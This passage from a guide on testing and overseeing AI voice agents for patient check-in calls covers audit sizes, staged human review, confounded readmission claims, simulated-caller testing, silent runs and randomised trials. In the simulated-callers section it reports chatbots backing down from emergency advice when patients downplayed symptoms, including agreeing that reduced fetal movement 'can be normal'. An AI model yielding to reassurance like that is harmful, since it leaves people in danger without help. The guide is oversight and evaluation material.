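which is the highest rate that the clean result leaves plausible.

| Calls reviewed, none with a serious error | Serious errors could still affect | Listening time at 1.5 minutes a call |
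|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 calls in 100 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 7.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 75 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 750 hours |

The same formula gives the audit size needed to find a hidden problem. If one unflagged call in 1,000 involves someone in trouble, reviewing 1,000 unflagged calls gives a 63% chance of finding at least one such case, and a 95% chance requires reviewing about 3,000. A service that makes 1,000 calls a week and audits 2.5% of the unflagged ones would take about two and a half years to review 3,000.

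Whether one hidden case per 1,000 calls is acceptable depends on how many people are in trouble. The agent is catching 95% of them if 20 in every 1,000 are in trouble, but only half if two are.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every serious error. A reviewer who notices 70% of them has to hear about 4,300 calls for the same 95% chance. A manager can measure the share a reviewer notices by mixing recordings with known problems into the queue, which also gives the reviewer a reason to keep listening.

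A good screening model reduces the number of calls people must review. If it selects a tenth of the unflagged calls and these contain 60% of the hidden cases, reviewing about 500 of the selected calls gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The random sample is still needed to estimate how many cases remain in the other nine-tenths.

### Loosening review in stages

A service can start with a person checking every call and reduce the checking as its record of error-free calls grows.

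By the formula above, 100 calls without a serious error would still allow a rate of 3%, which may be tolerable for appointment reminders. A check-in service that might miss a heart attack needs a longer record. The numbers here are a suggestion:

| Stage | What a person does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listens to every call the same day | After 300 calls in a row without a serious error |
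| 2 | Reads every transcript the same day and listens to one call in ten | After 3,000 calls in a row without a serious error |
| 3 | Reviews flagged calls, calls the screening model picks out and a random sample of the rest | This stage is permanent |

A service making 1,000 calls a week could finish the first two stages in about a month. But software that mishears someone once will tend to do it again, so 3,000 calls to 500 people, six each, are less reassuring than single calls to 3,000 people. The service should return to the first stage after a serious error, a model update, or the addition of a new group, such as speakers of another language.

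### Calls that always need a person

Calls that bypass the escalation threshold need a person at every stage, however good the agent's record. These include calls in which someone describes an emergency, mentions suicide or asks for a human. Any call in which the agent promised to alert somebody but the log contains no alert also needs a person. That person should take over during the call or straight afterwards.

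By the end of the same day, someone should listen to any call in which:

- the person gave a worrying answer and then withdrew it, refused help or hung up
- the software could not make out the answers, or the person barely spoke
- somebody else answered, or the agent could not confirm who was speaking
- the agent discussed medicines or gave advice outside its approved text
- the person was getting a first call, or a first call after a hospital stay

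A person must also decide whether the service should send police to a client's home, tell a relative something the client asked to keep private, or take a client off the list because they have stopped answering.

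## Testing the programme before and after launch

Reviewing calls shows whether the agent handled them properly, but not whether the calls help the people who receive them. Sellers usually try to prove a benefit by comparing patients who answered the phone with patients who did not. HealthLeaders reported that 7.9% of patients who answered one health system's automated questions returned to hospital, compared with 14.1% of those the system couldn't reach. CipherHealth, which sells outreach calls, used the same kind of comparison to claim that its calls prevented 7,165 readmissions at a university hospital over three years. At the company's figure of $14,000 per readmission, that would save about $100 million.

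Becker's Hospital Review's *Breaking the discharge bottleneck* reports that about 30% of patients at Universal Health Services, a US hospital chain, complete a call with Hippocratic AI's agent. An executive at the chain said that patients who complete a call have a readmission rate about 5% lower than those who don't. These figures don't show that the calls prevented readmissions.

### Why people who answer do better anyway

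In this invented example, a service phones 1,000 people after discharge, and the call has no effect on anyone. Frailer people return to hospital more often and are less likely to pick up.

| | Answer the call | Return to hospital | Don't answer | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 fitter people (10% return) | 420 | 42 | 180 | 18 |
| 400 frailer people (30% return) | 160 | 48 | 240 | 72 |
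| Everyone | 580 | 90 (15.5%) | 420 | 90 (21.4%) |

The people who answered have a readmission rate 28% lower than those who didn't, although the call had no effect. A busier call centre or a better voice wouldn't change that.

*Assessing the Impact of Nurse Post-Discharge Telephone Calls* found this pattern among medical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Of those who completed a nurse's call, 5.8% returned within 30 days, compared with 8.6% of those who did not. After the researchers adjusted for patients' social and medical characteristics, the odds of returning were still 29% lower for those who completed a call. When they also adjusted for each patient's likelihood of receiving the call, the difference shrank to 9% and was no longer statistically clear (interval 31% lower to 20% higher). A vendor's assurance that its figures "adjust for age and illness" is therefore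 not enough.

### The 22-hospital programme

Strauchova (2026) writes in *AI Voice Agents in Healthcare*, a page for the calling-software company CloudTalk, that a 22-hospital programme "nearly halved readmissions simply by reaching more patients". The claim goes back to *Implementing a Discharge Follow-up Phone Call Program Reduces Readmission Rates* (2023), in which nurses, not an AI system, placed 137,515 calls over 21 months and reached 57.9% of patients within a week of discharge.

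| Returned to hospital | Reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Within 7 days | 2.91% | 4.73% |
| Within 30 days | 11.00% | 12.17% |
| Between days 8 and 30 (by subtraction) | 8.09% | 7.44% |

The "near halving" is a 38% difference in the first week. The difference over 30 days is 10%, and after the first week, patients the nurses had reached came back slightly more often than the others.

Timing alone could produce this pattern, even if the calls had no effect. A patient who goes back to hospital on the second day isn't at home to answer on the third, so they count as "not reached". If that happened to only about 8 of every 1,000 patients discharged, it would account for the whole first-week gap. The calls may also have postponed some returns, but the comparison isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

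*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* calls this problem immortal time, a period of follow-up when the study's design makes it impossible for one group to have the outcome. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives an example from Ontario, where researchers followed 22,620 older people after a hospital stay for chronic lung disease. They counted anyone who collected an inhaled steroid within 90 days as a user, and found 29% fewer deaths among users. But patients had to live long enough to collect the prescription, so many of the earliest deaths were automatically counted among the non-users.

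### The Kaiser cohort

The bias can also make the calls look worse than they are. Nguyen, Baecker and colleagues (2021), in *Association between post-hospital clinic and telephone follow-up provider visits*, studied 213,513 patients who went home from 15 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Southern California. They compared patients who had a follow-up appointment within a week, in a clinic or by phone, with those who had none. Schedulers offered phone appointments mainly to patients who would struggle to reach a clinic, and a quarter of those who took one couldn't walk when they left hospital, compared with 15% of patients who had no appointment.

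| Compared with no appointment | Clinic | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 12.6% v 14.2% | 17.3% v 14.2% |
| Hazard ratio, counting an appointment only from the day it took place | 1.34 | 1.85 |
| The same, after balancing the groups for age, frailty and illness | 0.83 | 0.97 |

In the same records, clinic appointments look helpful, then harmful, then helpful again, depending on the analysis. Phone appointments look harmful until the researchers balance the groups, and then make no clear difference (interval 0.90 to 1.05). Among high-risk medical patients, readmissions were 9% lower with a phone appointment in the balanced comparison, but the researchers had tested many subgroups and call the effect marginal. They also warn that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure. More data can't remove that doubt, so a programme needs to build its comparison group in advance.

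### Simulated callers

Before the agent phones anyone, developers can test it on patients simulated by software. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) tested three working health chatbots this way in India, South Africa and Kenya, through the same WhatsApp numbers that patients use. Local staff checked the simulated patients against real conversations. The most important fault appeared only after several turns, when the chatbots recognised an emergency but withdrew their advice after the patient played it down. One agreed with a simulated patient, 32 weeks pregnant, that reduced movement "can be normal" after she suggested that babies sleep a lot.

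People on check-in calls also take back worrying answers, so every emergency scenario should include a caller who does this. The team revised and retested each chatbot over two to four rounds. Some of the researchers work for UserTrace, which offers the testing system, but a buyer can easily check for the fault independently.

Each scenario needs repeated runs. By the audit formula, it takes about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run in 20.

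Simulated patients are a poor test of how often an agent raises false alarms. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 language models playing psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on symptom questionnaires. On the main depression questionnaire, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of responses, compared with roughly half of responses from real people. An agent tested on such patients rarely has to recognise that a symptom is absent. Giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words restored between half and two-thirds of the missing variety.

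Simulated people are also easier to talk to than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer-service tasks normally given to simulated customers. The simulators volunteered full information early and seldom objected to mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

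The same gap appears in medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, most of whom consulted a chatbot. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. When the researchers replaced the people with simulated users, the scores rose and only weakly matched the real results. Newer models are better than the ones tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), but a better model still can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the person's first message left out information the chatbot needed.

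A service should therefore use simulation to find faults, not to certify that there are none. Next, people like those on the list should test the programme by playing written parts over an ordinary phone line.

### A silent run

In a silent run, software works in its intended setting on current cases, but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. An outreach agent can't be entirely silent, because it has to talk to people. Instead, staff can listen to every call the same day and act on what they hear, without seeing the agent's flags. Afterwards, the manager compares the agent's flags with the staff's decisions and with what happened to each person.

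This arrangement also avoids an ethical problem that *Transforming sepsis management* raises about silent systems, which may produce a useful warning that no clinician sees. If a hidden flag turns out to mark an emergency that the listener missed, staff should act on it at once and record the miss.

The run has to last until it includes enough calls involving someone in trouble. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 10 percentage points, the service needs about 35 such calls. That takes about 1,750 calls in total if 20 in every 1,000 involve someone in trouble, and 17,500 if only 2 do. *The silent trial* likewise advises hospitals to check that they see enough patients to finish the trial in a reasonable time.

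A review led by Adelaide University, described in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found that researchers run silent trials in widely varying ways and lack clear guidelines. Silent trials can reveal errors and technical failures, but they can't show whether staff save time or decide differently once they see the output, a limit that *High Time for Pathology AI* describes for laboratory software.

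### Randomising the offer of a call

To find out whether calls help, the service should randomly choose who is offered them, then compare outcomes for everyone offered calls, including people who never pick up, with outcomes for everyone not offered them. Those who never pick up count because the commissioner is paying for a programme that some people will ignore.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee did this with a nurse's call. Yiadom, Domenico and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a Follow-up Telephone Call Program on 30-Day Readmissions (FUTR-30)*, randomised all 3,054 patients going home from its general medicine wards. Within 30 days, 14.9% of those assigned to a call had been readmitted, compared with 15.3% of the others. Dan Byrne, one of the researchers, said that without randomising, the team "would likely have been fooled into believing it worked" (Vanderbilt University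 Medical Center, *Follow-up calls don't impact readmission, mortality rates*, 2020).

A service with more people than places can assign places by lottery, which is at least as fair as first come, first served. If everyone will eventually get calls, the lottery can decide who starts now and who starts in six months. Software should make the draw after the person has agreed to automated calls, and staff should not be able to change it. Because the draw leaves out people who refused, the trial's results apply only to people willing to be called.

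### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the readmission rates without and with the calls. The figure 7.85 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically clear result if the effect is real, at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 20% to 18%, the sum is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004, or about 6,000 people.

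| True fall in readmissions | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 900 |
| 20% to 18% | 6,000 |
| 20% to 19% | 25,000 |
| 20% to 19.5% | 100,000 |

Unanswered calls move a trial down this table because they dilute the effect it is trying to detect. Suppose a completed call prevents a tenth of readmissions, and everyone's risk is 20%. If 25% of people complete the call, as in Hippocratic AI's mammogram programme, the readmission rate for the whole group falls only to 19.5%. If 92% do, as in the AI heart-failure pilot, it falls to about 18.2%, and the trial needs about 7,000 people in each group instead of 100,000. Improving the answer rate first is much cheaper than running the larger trial. Vanderbilt's callers missed 40% of patients. The hospital then began confirming phone numbers before discharge and telling patients to expect a call, and its new call centre reported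 reaching everyone in its first week.

A trial with 500 people in each group has only about a one in eight chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 18%. If it does get a statistically clear result, the measured drop will be about five points or more, over twice the true one. Most small trials of a modestly useful service will therefore miss the benefit, and the few that detect it will overstate it. Even Vanderbilt's trial couldn't rule out a two-point drop, since its interval ran from 2.9 points fewer readmissions to 2.1 points more.

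Trivedi and colleagues assigned four people to AI calls for each one in the comparison group. A trial split that way needs 56% more people in total than one with equal groups, or about 19,000 instead of 12,000 to detect the two-point fall.

### Why automated calls make a large trial affordable

An automated caller can assign people to groups at random, phone thousands of them with the same script and log each attempt, while researchers count readmissions in both groups from hospital records. Penn Medicine randomised nearly 60,000 patients to reminder calls in four weeks this way. The 22 hospitals placed about 6,500 calls a month, so if they had called only a random half of their patients, they could have enrolled 12,000 people in under two months.

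Repeated check-in calls cost more, because staff still have to respond to the people the agent flags. Phoning 6,000 people weekly for six months, at five minutes a call, would take nurses 13,000 hours. An agent would save those hours, but at the heart-failure pilot's rate of 2.4 minutes per patient per week, nurses would still spend about 6,200 hours on the flags. The service would need the same nurse time, so a commissioner who can't afford it for a trial can't afford the service.

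Few medical AI products have had a test of this kind. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States were linked to registered prospective trials.

### Comparing two thresholds in a live service

Once a service is running, withholding calls may be hard to justify, but the service can still test its escalation threshold. In the earlier worked example, the strict setting produced 106 flags a week and the loose setting added 299 more, two of which were real. Staff would phone everyone flagged at the strict setting, and the people behind the extra flags would be randomly assigned to a call that day or at the next scheduled time. After 25 weeks there would be about 50 real cases among the extra flags, half of them phoned at once. That is enough to see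 whether the earlier call brought treatment forward by days, but far too few to detect a difference in deaths.

Emergencies, mentions of suicide and requests to speak to a person stay outside the lottery. The extra work also needs its own staff. If the same nurses handle all the flags, the extra 150 phone calls a week will delay help for everyone else, and comparing the two halves won't reveal the delay. A service that can't separate the staff can switch everyone on its list between the two settings in randomly chosen weeks and compare response times.

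### What to measure besides admissions

A trial also needs to measure whether people got help sooner and what burden the calls placed on them. It should collect outcomes in the same way from both groups, because otherwise the service will notice more problems among the people it phones.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time from first symptom to treatment | Ask each treated person when the problem began, and take the treatment date from records. |
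| Missed cases | Count people who died, needed an ambulance or went into hospital within a week of an unflagged call, then review the call. |
| False visits | Count visits that found nobody in trouble, and list forced entries separately. |
| Deaths at home | Use death records, and note how long it took for someone to find the person. |
| Distress | Have someone who doesn't know the person's group ask a few fixed questions, including of people who have left. |
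| Withdrawals | Record the date and reason, and report poorer and frailer people separately. |
| Staff hours | Include call-backs, unanswered calls, visits and reviews as well as time on flags. |

Deaths also distort readmission figures, because someone who has died can't return to hospital. In the Kaiser cohort, 3.6% of the phone group died within 30 days, against 1.9% of those with no appointment, and the researchers had to allow for this. The main measure in the Pennsylvania sepsis trial, days spent alive and at home, combines deaths and hospital stays in a single number.

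### When to stop

The manager should write the stopping rules before launch and give someone outside the programme the authority to apply them. Some events should pause the agent after a single case:

- it reassured someone who then came to serious harm from the problem they had described
- it failed to pass on a clear emergency
- it promised an alert that never reached anybody

During a pause, staff take over the calls. If responders miss their time limit in more than a tenth of escalated cases for two weeks in a row, the service should stop adding people until the responders catch up.

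Deaths need a numerical rule, because some will occur in both groups by chance. For groups of equal size, a trial could use these limits:

| Deaths in both groups so far | Pause if the called group has at least |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16 |
| 30 | 22 |
| 40 | 28 |

If the calls have no effect on deaths, each check has less than a 1% chance of stopping the trial by mistake, and the three together have at most about a 2% chance. Checking more often without stricter limits would raise that risk. The Mayo Clinic trial, where 15 of the 19 deaths were in the monitored group, would have crossed the same 1% limit. But the rule reliably detects only large harms. If calls raised deaths by a quarter, the check at 40 deaths would detect it about one time in 20, so the final analysis must compare deaths again.

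### When to test again

A trial result applies to the service that the researchers tested. The table suggests which tests to repeat after a change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or speech software | Simulated callers, then a silent run on the same calls while the old version stays in charge |
| New script or instructions | Simulated callers, then people playing parts |
| New population, such as speakers of another language or people with dementia | Every step, including random assignment if the service claims a health benefit |
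| New responders, hours or time limits | A timed rehearsal, then a comparison of response times before and after |
| No deliberate change, but flags, unanswered calls or missed cases move outside their usual range | A review of recent calls, then a silent run if the cause is unclear |

Someone has to notice these changes and have the power to act on them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found repeated recommendations that clinical AI should have an owner, a way to report problems and a plan for retiring it, but little direct evidence of how organisations do this. An outreach service should name a member of its own staff, not the supplier's, who can order a retest or switch the agent off.
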